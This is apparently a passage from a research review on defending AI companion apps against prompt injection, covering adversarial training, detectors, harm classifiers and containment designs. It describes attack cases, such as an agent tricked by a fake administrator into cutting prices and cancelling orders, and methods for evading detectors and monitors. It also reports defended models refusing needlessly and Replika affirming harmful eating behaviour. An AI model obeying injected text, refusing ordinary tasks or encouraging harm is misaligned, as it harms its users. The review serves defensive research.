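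The attacker then writes a draft and tests it. The program puts the draft into the email, runs the defender and returns a record of what the defender did. Often it also returns the probabilities the defender assigned to its output, which can help the attacker judge how close a failed draft came to succeeding. The attacker can revise the draft as often as its budget allows, or write a short script that tries many variants. In a separate experiment, an attacker that revised its drafts this way succeeded more often than one that made the same number of unrelated attempts.

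When the attacker submits a final version, automatic checks test whether a real outsider could have placed it in the email. The sender of an email, for example, controls its text but not how the mail software works. An attack that fails these checks earns no reward, so the attacker cannot win by cheating. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it into the email and lets the defender continue from there. The attacker earns a reward if the attack reached its goal, and the defender earns one if it ignored the attack and found the appointment.

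Finally, reinforcement learning updates both models. The attacker's update improves the approximate solution to the formula's inner problem, and the defender's update is a step towards solving the outer one. OpenAI repeated these rounds at a scale similar to the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models, and Wallace and colleagues call this the largest documented safety training run.

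### Many defenders, and a reward for finishing the task

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attacks. The defender then practised against only that class, which is the same problem as training on a fixed list. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different kinds of attack. Since no single attack beats them all, the attacker gets more reward if it first probes the defender it faces. In a test with nine defenders with fixed parameters, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the other eight.

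Training both sides at once also made the attacker more versatile. Attackers trained against fixed defenders became good at beating those defenders but did worse against unfamiliar ones. In self-play, later versions of the attacker beat almost every version of the defender more often than earlier attackers did.

Training rewards defenders for finishing the user's task, which keeps them from learning to avoid attacks by refusing to act. A companion that refuses to open any email can't follow an injection in one. If training rewarded only resistance, a defender could learn to stop whenever it read something unusual, and the user would not get her appointment time.

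### GPT-Red against people, and GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

To compare GPT-Red with human attackers, Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a public competition in late 2025, removed the human-written attacks and had models write new ones against a defender, GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors without access to the defender, and considerably better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios than GPT-5.5 did in either case. The researchers caution that people may still come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

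On ten internal tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did similarly well on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The message that worked falsely identified its sender as a trusted administrator. An attacker could likewise practise on an imitation of a companion before attacking the real one.

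OpenAI then included attacks from GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6. It sorted one collection of attacks by how often they succeeded, trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also reserved whole datasets and the entire field of software work for testing. GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks across these reserved tests, and 89% on the test where it did best. When GPT-Red launched new attacks on it in the competition scenarios, their average success rate was below 4%. On a set of attacks that imitate the model's own private reasoning, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6.

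GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, apart from one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. This result is weaker evidence than the others, because the attacks were a fixed list replayed word for word. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent Gemini models and some Claude models also fail less than 1% of the time on attacks from this competition. The figure below 4% is more informative because it comes from a live attacker, GPT-Red. However, GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so another attacker might find weaknesses that GPT-Red misses.

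OpenAI tested its own models with an attacker it has not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. The attacker could usually change only one tool response or a few unimportant files, and it had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks. In other respects the tests were harsher than real conditions. The attacker saw the defender's complete record after each attempt, which few outsiders can see, and the competition test left out the protections that a finished product adds around the model.

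### SecPO and the choice of reference

Most companies and universities can't train an attacker on this scale. Chen, Peng and colleagues published a cheaper method in October 2026. It uses an existing language model to search for attacks and changes what the defender learns from them.

Their starting point is direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method behind Meta-SecAlign. Each training example contains a good answer, y⁺, which does what the user asked, and a bad one, y⁻, which follows the injection. The loss is −log σ(m), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and

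m = β [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x_inj) / π_θ(y⁻|x_inj) ) − log( π₀(y⁺|x_inj) / π₀(y⁻|x_inj) ) ].

Here π_θ is the model in training, π₀ is the original undefended model, x_inj is the input with the injection, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the new model's preference for the good answer grows stronger than the original's. This comparison keeps the new model close to the original, which protects its other abilities. But the original is a poor reference here because it is vulnerable to injections, and the formula evaluates it on an input that contains one.

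SecPO replaces x_inj in the second logarithm with x_clean, the same input without the injection. Suppose the original model is eight times as likely to forward the private message as to answer the question after reading the manipulated email, but 6,000 times as likely to answer as to forward after reading the clean one. Under DPO, m is zero when the new model, given the manipulated email, matches the original's 1 to 8 odds of answering rather than forwarding. Under SecPO, those odds must reach 6,000 to 1 for the same loss. The two formulas nearly coincide when an injection hardly affects the original model, so SecPO concentrates on the examples where the injection misleads it.

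During training, a second model proposes eight attacks per example, a third scores the results, and the search continues from the best one for 30 rounds. The model trains on the strongest of these 240 attempts against its current version. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end processors. The genetic search succeeded 89.1% of the time under Meta-SecAlign, 29.2% after training on the stronger attacks alone, and 12.3% when the researchers also changed the loss function.

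They then reused the stored attacks to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, without generating new ones. The genetic search succeeded against the trained model in 13.3% of cases, compared with 93.7% under Meta-SecAlign. Training on a fixed list of attacks can therefore give substantial protection if the attacks are strong and varied enough. It protected the model much less with the old loss, which left the success rate at 60.9%.

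PISmith succeeded in only 1.8% of cases against this model, but that may only mean that it found too few early successes to learn from. Chen, Peng and colleagues also tested SecOPD, a related defence in its original form. PISmith succeeded against SecOPD in 9.0% of cases within ten attempts, while the genetic search succeeded in 86.7% within 800.

The attacks that still worked on the hardened Qwen model usually presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the user's task. Of 1,838 injections in realistic agent tasks, 140 succeeded, and in 75 of those cases the agent also completed the user's task. In a smaller test with the genetic search, the median successful attack cost $13.20, which would be unlikely to deter someone trying to get a person's bank details.

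### Checking each action against the user's request

Reasoning-enabled task alignment (RETA), which He and colleagues published in June 2026, trains the model to do an explicit check before each action. The model has to identify anything in the retrieved text meant to redirect it, and explain how its next action follows from the user's request alone. The check relies on the request because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly but can't change what the user asked for.

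The training has two stages. In the first, an attacker model learns to break the undefended model, and it earns an extra reward for variety. Another language model describes the strategy behind each new attack and rates from 1 to 5 how well a collection of known strategies explains it. If the rating is E, the reward for variety is

1 − (E − 1)/4,

so a familiar trick earns nothing and an entirely new one earns 1. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful new strategies to the collection, and repeating them pays less from then on.

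In the second stage, the defender trains on the successful attacks. It earns one reward if the injected task fails, another if the user's task succeeds, and a smaller one for the quality of its reasoning. Unlike GPT-Red, the attacker does not keep adapting while the defender learns.

He and colleagues tested the result with six adaptive attack methods on 40 cases from AgentDojo. The average success rate fell from 32.1% to 2.92% for Qwen3-4B and from 14.2% to 3.75% for Llama-3.1-8B. With Meta-SecAlign, the rates were 12.5% and 5.00%. The two results for Llama correspond to 9 and 12 successful attacks out of 240, too small a difference to rank the defences. The attackers also seem fairly weak, because they failed most of the time even against the undefended models, in cases the researchers had chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable.

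Variety in training improved the defence. The genetic search succeeded in 50.0% of cases against a defender trained only on fixed templates, compared with 7.5% against the complete method. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that an instruction was untrustworthy and then carried it out anyway. The reward depended on the outcome of the whole task, and nothing checked whether each action agreed with the reasoning before it.

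### What robustness costs

Both methods are meant to keep the model as useful as before. The table compares them on AgentDojo, with the genetic search as the attack. The two studies used different cases and search budgets, so only rows for the same model are comparable.

| Model and training | Attacks that succeed | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 89.7% |
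| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 90.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, undefended | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, RETA | 7.5% | 60.8% |

SecPO shows no measurable loss here, and its average over six tests of instruction following, science and mathematics was 89.1%, against 88.9% for the undefended model. With RETA, Qwen3-4B completes one fewer task out of 97, and Llama-3.1-8B three fewer. Under adaptive attack, however, the Qwen model completed only 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA, compared with 69.2% with Meta-SecAlign. RETA also makes the model slower and more expensive to run, because it must reason before acting.

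He and colleagues traced part of the loss to excessive caution. The model sometimes treated everything in a retrieved text as dangerous, including details it needed for the user's task. Commercial models can have the same problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that, without an attack, Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the 60 tasks in AgentDyn, slightly fewer than the much smaller undefended Qwen3.6-27B at 71.7%. They attributed much of the shortfall to needless refusals. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, completed 83.3%. Wallace and colleagues planned to measure such refusals in GPT-5.6 but gave no figures.

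A model could be both safe and useful if it responded to a manipulated email exactly as it would to the clean one. These goals conflict because the model can't always tell which parts of an email to ignore. SecPO simplifies the problem by relying on software to label all text as trusted or untrusted, and training the model to ignore instructions in the untrusted text. But a user who tells her companion to "do whatever the clinic's email asks" wants it to follow some instructions in untrusted text. The companion should fill in the clinic's form but ignore a request for her bank password. Chen, Peng and colleagues consider this kind of judgment an unsolved problem.

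### Outside attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's figures show each recent model resisting injections better than the one before. Some independent evidence supports this. *Divide and Inject* (2026) studied injections that arrive in fragments, which the agent itself must assemble. In one comparison, attacks on GPT-5.1, which had not been trained against strong automated attackers, succeeded in 66.7% of email cases, 44.4% of GitHub cases and 37.0% of cases on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The rates for GPT-5.6 Luna were 37.0%, 7.4% and zero. The samples were small, since the percentages fit about 27 cases per setting.

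Yin, Jin and colleagues report less reassuring results. Within ten attempts, their attacker succeeded in nearly all of the AgentDyn cases on GPT-5.6 Luna and almost half of those on Terra. This may contradict OpenAI, depending on how the company trained each variant, which is unclear from the published accounts. Wallace and colleagues refer only to "GPT-5.6", without naming a variant.

If both variants trained on GPT-Red's attacks, the training evidently did not protect Luna from an attacker that had practised on it, and only partly protected Terra. If neither did, these results have little bearing on GPT-Red. Either way, a company building a companion can't assume that a robustness figure for a model family applies to the variant it uses.

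OpenAI had used predecessors of GPT-Red to train every new model since GPT-5.2, including GPT-5.5, but the adapted attacks in *BrowseSafe++* still succeeded against GPT-5.5 in about two thirds of cases. This kind of training has made models more resistant, but up to GPT-5.5 it had not stopped a persistent attacker.

Attackers can also practise on the weaker models in a family to get better at attacking the stronger ones. The attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained made little progress against Terra unless it had first practised on the weaker Luna. A developer that hardens its best model but keeps selling a more vulnerable one from the same family gives attackers a model to practise on.

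Wallace and colleagues hope for a cycle in which better attackers produce more robust models, which in turn train better attackers. Attackers built by outsiders are improving too. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind had teams of AI agents search for injections, sharing notes and their best attempts. They tested four Gemini models and several openly available ones, but not GPT-5.6. Every model became markedly less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. Most of the test goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, because a model may refuse an obviously harmful action without recognising the injection. This distinction matters for companions because a manipulative suggestion from a friend may also look harmless.

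### Conversations that last months

In most of these tests, the attacker gets one opportunity within one task, and the test ends when the task does. He and colleagues state that their evaluation leaves out attacks that work through memory, repeated messages or later sessions. Someone who targets a companion could send a series of emails over several months, each of them innocent on its own. In the formula, the attacker would then choose a whole sequence of texts:

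min_θ E_z [ max_{p₁, …, p_T} L(θ; z, p₁, …, p_T) ],

where T is the number of occasions and the effect of each text may depend on what the companion remembers of the earlier ones. The number of possible attacks grows enormously with T, and the attacker may have to wait weeks to learn whether the first message helped. There is some encouraging evidence from shorter tasks. In 123 cases with injections in at least two places, the SecPO model failed in 3.3% and the undefended model in 51.2%. All of those injections belonged to a single task, however.

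Developers would also need to report failures per month of use as well as per attempt. If a companion read one malicious email a day and each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 180 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 16%.

Real attempts are not independent, as the results for ten attempts showed, so the true figure could be much lower. But a developer would have to observe about 3,000 independent attempts without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. A test with 40 cases and no successes would still be compatible with a rate of about 7%.

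Long-term memory poses another problem for methods that rely on labels. An email arrives labelled as untrusted, but the companion may summarise it in a note and retrieve the note weeks later alongside the user's own statements. A convincing test would check whether the label is still attached when the note is retrieved, and whether the model still acts on it after hundreds of sessions.

The test would also have to measure whether the model remains a good companion. Existing studies count completed purchases, correct calculations and accurate answers, which a program can check. They don't measure whether a hardened model stays in character, remembers what matters to the user or reacts sensibly when she passes on a worrying message from a relative. A model that has learned to distrust outside text might handle such a message badly. To measure these qualities, researchers would have to test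 the hardened and original models in the same long conversations, with and without attacks, and have people judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

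## Detecting and containing malicious instructions

Adversarial training makes a companion harder to hijack but doesn't stop every attack, so companies add protection outside the model. A detector flags malicious text or behaviour. Containment limits what a companion can do after it reads untrusted text, even if no detector flagged the attack. Most of the experiments below tested either standalone detectors or general software agents. Of the two studies directly about companionship, one tested language models in the role of a companion and the other tested Replika.

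### Scores, thresholds and rare attacks

A detector is a classifier that scores how likely each text is to be an attack, and the surrounding software blocks the text if its score reaches a threshold. Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless texts.

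Suppose a companion service screens 10 million texts, of which 100 contain an attack, with a detector that has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 99 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 9,999,900 harmless texts, or about 100,000. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

99 / (99 + 99,999) ≈ 0.1%,

or about one in a thousand. In general, if π is the share of texts that contain an attack, R the recall and F the false-positive rate,

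precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless texts, for half the alarms to be real at the same recall.

If the service blocks every flagged text, a user who asks about her hospital appointment may get no answer because the detector flagged the hospital's email. If employees review the flagged texts instead, they have to read roughly a thousand private messages to find one attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore distinguishes between ranking attacks above harmless texts and making good decisions about which texts to block. A detector can rank well and still be unsuitable for blocking.

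Long documents raise the false-positive rate of detectors that divide a document into short overlapping windows and flag the whole document if any window scores too high. With N windows and a false-positive rate of p per window, the rate for the document is 1 − (1 − p)^N if the errors are independent. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives the example of a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, where a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for the document.

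Published tests seldom show how a detector performs when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors that monitor agents. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The researchers then calculated how one of their own detectors would perform if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. The detector ranked a random hijacked session above a random harmless one 88% of the time, yet it would raise about 12 false alarms for every correct alarm. The 2% rate is 2,000 times the attack rate in the example above.

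### Detectors that read text

Most available detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless texts. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen of them on text that agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and transaction records. To get examples that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo without any attack. Liu also ran the same calls with injections in place to see which outputs changed.

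At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged between 0% and 78.5% of the harmless outputs. PIGuard, a detector from 2025, gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs, and since a single false alarm can stop a task, it would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged only 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a common test made of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They had also trained it on attacks from another collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed attacks from that collection inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those used in its training and 55.8% of the others. It had evidently learned to recognise attacks in a particular kind of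 text.

The best detector in both agent tests, Horizon-Labs, was trained on text in the format that agents read. It caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in a customer-service simulation, with hardly any false alarms. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%. Liu calls these detection rates upper bounds because the attacks were fixed and not adapted to the detectors. None of the test sets contained conversations with an AI companion.

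Companion conversations may be particularly difficult for such detectors. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors on harmless texts about security and related subjects, collected from public sources. Its best detector scored above 0.98 out of 1 on an ordinary test of recall and precision combined, but it flagged about a third of these texts. It flagged 59.1% of those that gave the model a persona, asked it to imagine a situation or told it to run a command, and 24.7% of the rest. People who role-play with a companion often ask it to pretend or imagine things, so a detector trained mainly on attacks against office software might block much of their normal conversation.

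Shire and Kim could not solve the problem by moving the threshold. They also added 419 harmless but suspicious-looking examples to the training data. False alarms on similarly written texts fell from 48.1% to 0.1%, but on the texts from public sources they fell only from 31.4% to 31.0%. A company building a companion would probably need harmless examples from its own users' conversations, which are some of the most private data it holds.

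### Borrowing methods from other fields

In April 2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposed adapting seven techniques from other disciplines to look for signals that ordinary text classifiers miss. By the July revision, Munirathinam, an independent researcher, had built four of them into an open-source tool. Munirathinam also carried out the evaluation.

One detector uses a technique from biology, where researchers align two protein sequences to find related stretches despite mutations. It aligns a text with 187 known attack phrases and counts synonyms as partial matches. A system based on fixed patterns caught one of the 60 attacks in a public collection. Adding the alignment detector raised this to 14, with no false alarms among 56 harmless texts. On a separate set of 339 harmless texts chosen to look suspicious, false alarms rose from 3 to 13.

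Another technique uses forensic linguistics to detect the second author that an injection adds to a document, by looking for sudden changes in features such as sentence length and vocabulary. On 80 documents that Munirathinam had generated for the purpose, this style detector helped the system find all 30 attacks instead of 24. On 50 new business documents, where the attacks matched the tone of the surrounding text, the style detector found none of the 30. The rest of the evidence, like Liu's, shows that detectors do well on the kind of attack their developer had in mind. Across 8,276 attacks from three outside benchmarks, the pattern-based system caught about 92% of those that openly told the model to ignore its instructions and about 37% of the subtle ones.

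The other two techniques have had only software tests. One gives the agent fake tools that no legitimate task needs, so any attempt to use them raises an alarm. The other counts messages that score just below the threshold for blocking. After ten such messages from one source, the system lowered the threshold for that source and blocked the eleventh. This could suit a companion that receives a series of messages over several months, if the software can tell they come from the same source.

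### Detectors that read the model or its actions

A detector can also read a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Developers hope that these numbers reveal when the model has switched to a new task, even if the text that caused the switch looks innocent. Few comparable measurements of these detectors exist, and *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites work in which attackers evaded them too. A company that rents another firm's closed model can't use this approach without that firm's help, because it has no access to the activations.

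Other detectors analyse an agent's actions over time. Abbasi and colleagues trained several on records of tool calls from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions. When tested on sessions from AgentDojo, none ranked hijacked sessions above harmless ones better than chance. One kind of detector that failed this test was almost perfect when trained and tested on AgentDojo itself, so the detectors had learned features of the collection they were trained on rather than signs of hijacking.

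AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, transferred better. It prompts a language model to check whether the agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. The model receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the text that the agent read. The monitor rated a hijacked AgentDojo session as more suspicious than a harmless one 93% of the time. But with an openly available model and the monitor's standard rule for raising alarms, fewer than one alarm in ten would be real if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions. The researchers also ran all of these detectors on finished sessions. Used this way, a detector might reveal that a companion had forwarded a private message, but only after the message had gone.

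### How CompanionSafe finds and detects harmful replies

The detectors described so far look for signs of an outside attacker, whereas CompanionSafe, which Liao and colleagues built in October 2026, looks for harm in the companion's own replies. It uses simulated conversations, called CompanionEval, to expose failures, then trains its detector, CompanionGuard, on those failures.

The researchers divided 13 categories of harm into 135 specific behaviours, such as making a user doubt something she remembers correctly. To invent the users, they combined attributes such as age, mood and living situation into 39,000 candidates, removed those with contradictions and drew 100 for each category. GPT-4o then wrote a suitable companion for each user and a scenario of two sentences. The first sentence says what has happened and why the user turns to the companion, and the second describes a move in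 the conversation that tests the chosen behaviour. For example, a user who has quarrelled with her sister might ask the companion whether she needs anyone else. (This example is invented.)

The failure rate depends strongly on which model plays the user. In a trial with 130 settings and three companion models, the companions failed in 18.65% of dialogues when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user and in 5.13% when GPT-4o mini did. Liao and colleagues used Gemini for the full test because it exposed more failures. The model that judged the dialogues agreed closely with human annotators.

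The results show that a model can avoid most obviously dangerous content and still treat a user badly. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate, 3.80% averaged over the four conversation lengths. But it failed in 27% of the dialogues that tested infidelity, such as a companion declaring its love for someone else.

CompanionGuard reads a conversation up to the companion's latest reply and labels that reply as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm. The researchers built it by training Llama Guard 3, an existing safety detector with eight billion parameters, on 16,846 examples. When they trained it on whole dialogues, its false-positive rate was 45.90%. Cutting the dialogues off at the first harmful reply reduced this to 27.05%.

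The published scores imply that CompanionGuard caught 390 of the 528 harmful replies in the test set and wrongly flagged 89 of the 329 safe ones. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, without special training, were slightly better at separating safe replies from harmful ones, but CompanionGuard was better at identifying the kind of harm. It recognised controlling behaviour fairly well (a score of 78.12 out of 100) but disregard for the user's feelings poorly (24.00).

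CompanionGuard's advantage partly carried over to real conversations. On 2,123 Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit, it scored 59.32 for separating safe from harmful, while the original Llama Guard 3, given the same list of harms, scored 30.35. On another set of 1,391 real dialogues, CompanionGuard labelled 73.5% correctly. Since 971 of those dialogues were safe, a detector that labelled everything safe would have been right 69.8% of the time.

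A companion that withheld more than a quarter of its safe replies would be unusable. The rate might be lower in everyday conversation, because the test's safe examples came from dialogues that were about to go wrong, but the study did not measure this. For now, CompanionGuard seems better suited to helping developers find problems than to blocking replies automatically.

### Harm without an attacker

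A companion can harm its user without outside interference. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested the deployed Replika app with nine simulated users who either had a condition such as depression or an eating disorder or belonged to the incel community. Each first told Replika about ordinary parts of their life, so that the app had some history with them, and then raised sensitive subjects. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful, and in one scenario about an eating disorder the share was 62.5%. Replika mostly responded with curiosity and care, and it often affirmed what the user said when it should have objected.

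Nobody had planted instructions for Replika to follow, so the company would have to address these failures by changing the app's training, instructions or design, not by blocking malicious emails. After an outside attack, it would need to find the text that caused the behaviour and stop similar text from reaching the companion. CompanionSafe's term "attack success rate" blurs this difference, because its "attacker" is a simulated user who tests the companion's behaviour.

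The two problems also need different detectors. CompanionGuard checks replies for harm, so it would miss a hijacked companion that forwards a user's mail while chatting kindly with her. An injection detector that reads incoming text would miss a companion that encourages disordered eating on its own, because the text contains no injection.

Harmful replies may also be much more common than attacks, at least among vulnerable users, so a larger proportion of alarms would be real. If CompanionGuard had the same error rates on the Replika conversations as on its own test set, about one in three of its alarms would be real. Juneja and Lomidze chose high-risk users and subjects, so the proportion would be lower across all of an app's conversations.

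### When the attacker knows the defence

Developers usually test a defence on existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggested the changes, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget.

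The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the rate was as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. The table shows the results under adaptive attack. The tests differed between defences, so the figures cannot be used to rank them.

| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
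|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark trusted text or repeat the user's request | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
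| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a secret test task | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

The attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time even before the attacker knew how the defence worked. Human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected group of scenarios, while the genetic search succeeded in 69% of them.

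These attackers had advantages that few outsiders would have. When they attacked a detector, for example, their search received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. The results show that a well-equipped attacker can find successful attacks, but not how often an ordinary criminal would. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

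Munirathinam ran a similar test on a small scale. When the attacks were tailored to the alignment detector's design, it caught none of the 20, down from 19, and the style detector caught none, down from 20. The complete system still caught all 20 attacks that had evaded the style detector, but those attacks targeted only one of its parts, so the result doesn't show whether the system would catch attacks designed to evade all of them.

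Developers have since begun to test their defences against adaptive attackers, and the defences usually do worse than against fixed attacks. He and colleagues compared several defences on a small Qwen model and found that the strongest fixed attack succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average and the strongest adaptive one in 41.8%. *MINE* (2026) presents a filter that removes the suspicious passage and keeps the rest of the document. Its developers attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked and report that it gave more correct answers than any other defence they tested. Two of the others, including MELON, stopped most attacks but left the model unable to answer most questions. The result for MINE is encouraging, but its developers designed the attack themselves and tried only one kind.

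Models without a separate detector are also still vulnerable. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker was limited to 150 queries and 66% when the attacker had the full budget.

A simpler defence, using ordinary program code to check each reply before the user sees it, held in a narrow test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements for protecting secrets in a model's instructions against more than 20,000 attacks by a system that learned from its failures. Every arrangement that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while the code check let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is feasible when a program can recognise what must not leave the system, such as a password, but it would be much harder to write one for manipulative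 advice.

### Separating instructions from data

Containment applies the same principle to a companion's actions by enforcing rules in software that an injection can't rewrite. The best-known design, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), separates the user's instructions from untrusted data, which a language model alone can't reliably do.

CaMeL uses two language models, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design. The programmer Simon Willison had proposed this arrangement in 2023. One model, the planner, reads only the user's request and turns it into a short program. The other, the reader, processes untrusted text and returns the information the program needs, but it can't use tools.

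Suppose a user asks her companion to find the time of her hospital appointment and send it to her sister. The planner writes a program with four steps: search the mail for the appointment, have the reader extract the time, look up the sister's address in the contacts, and send her the time. Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages, the reader may be fooled, but the program has no step for forwarding them and the reader can't add one.

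The attacker might still manipulate the information that passes through the program. If the user had asked the companion to send her medical form to the address in the clinic's latest email, a forged email could supply the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a set of rules. One rule might require the user's consent before the companion sends medical information to an address it found in an email.

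*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) examines CaMeL and FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, and finds that neither gives a complete guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. FIDES, for example, doesn't track secrets that influence which step a program takes next. If a program sends one message when a diary mentions an illness and another when it doesn't, the recipient may learn about the illness even though no diary text has left the system.

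It was also unclear in mid-2026 how well such designs withstand determined attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposed testing CaMeL and Progent, another system that restricts actions, against attackers who know the rules. It called the outcome unknown and warned that researchers might be repeating the mistake they had made with earlier defences. Attackers may not need a technical flaw if they can persuade the user to approve an action.

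### What containment costs

A fixed plan is a problem when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of designs with a separate planner and reader. If a user asks her companion to do whatever the clinic's email says, the planner can't write the plan without knowing what is in the email.

*ATrust* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, measured the drop in task completion on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a fairly old model. The table shows the share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack.

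| Area | Undefended | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 64.58% | 55.56% |
| Slack messaging | 62.86% | 42.86% |
| Travel | 50.71% | 5.00% |
| Office work | 67.68% | 44.46% |
| Average | 61.46% | 36.97% |

With CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 0.71% of the travel cases and none of the others, compared with an average of 10.80% without it. For this model, CaMeL nearly eliminated a moderate risk but prevented the agent from completing about 40% of the tasks it could otherwise have done. A newer model might write better plans and fail fewer of those tasks.

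Another recent design reduced usefulness less, although it was tested on a different model, so the figures are not directly comparable. *Bounded Agents* (2026) restricts which actions an agent may take and asks for approval of some of them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and simulated human approval, it reduced usefulness on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points. A companion's user would have to make these decisions herself, and she might approve a bad request because it seems to come from a friend or because she has approved many harmless ones before.

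### Why conversation is harder to contain

Containment works best when a program can list the possible actions and check each one. A rule such as "send money only to saved payees" is easy to enforce because the program has the recipient's account number before it sends the money. Some tool use is harder to check. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* points out that when an agent operates a computer by clicking, a program can't tell what a click will do without knowing what is on the screen.

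A companion's main action in conversation is showing the user text, which it must be allowed to do. A forged email might give a false telephone number for the hospital. When the user asks for the number, the planner writes a correct program, the reader extracts what the program requested, and CaMeL shows her the attacker's number without breaking any rule. She then calls it, and no software checks her actions. The earlier results for GPT-5.5 as a browsing agent fit this pattern, since its answers were easier to manipulate than its actions.

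Labels can help in simple cases. The app could tell the user that a number came from an unknown sender's email, or refuse to display payment details from untrusted sources. Labelling becomes difficult when the companion gives advice, because untrusted text may influence its tone or what it chooses to mention without leaving any phrase that a program could label.

In friendly conversation, there is also little for the planner to plan. If a user says that a letter from her landlord has upset her, she may want sympathy and an opinion rather than a series of tool calls. The planner can't discuss the letter, because it must not read untrusted text. The reader could write the reply instead, without access to any tools. A malicious letter then couldn't make the companion send her mail to a stranger, but it could still influence what the companion tells her.

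## Planting false memories in a companion

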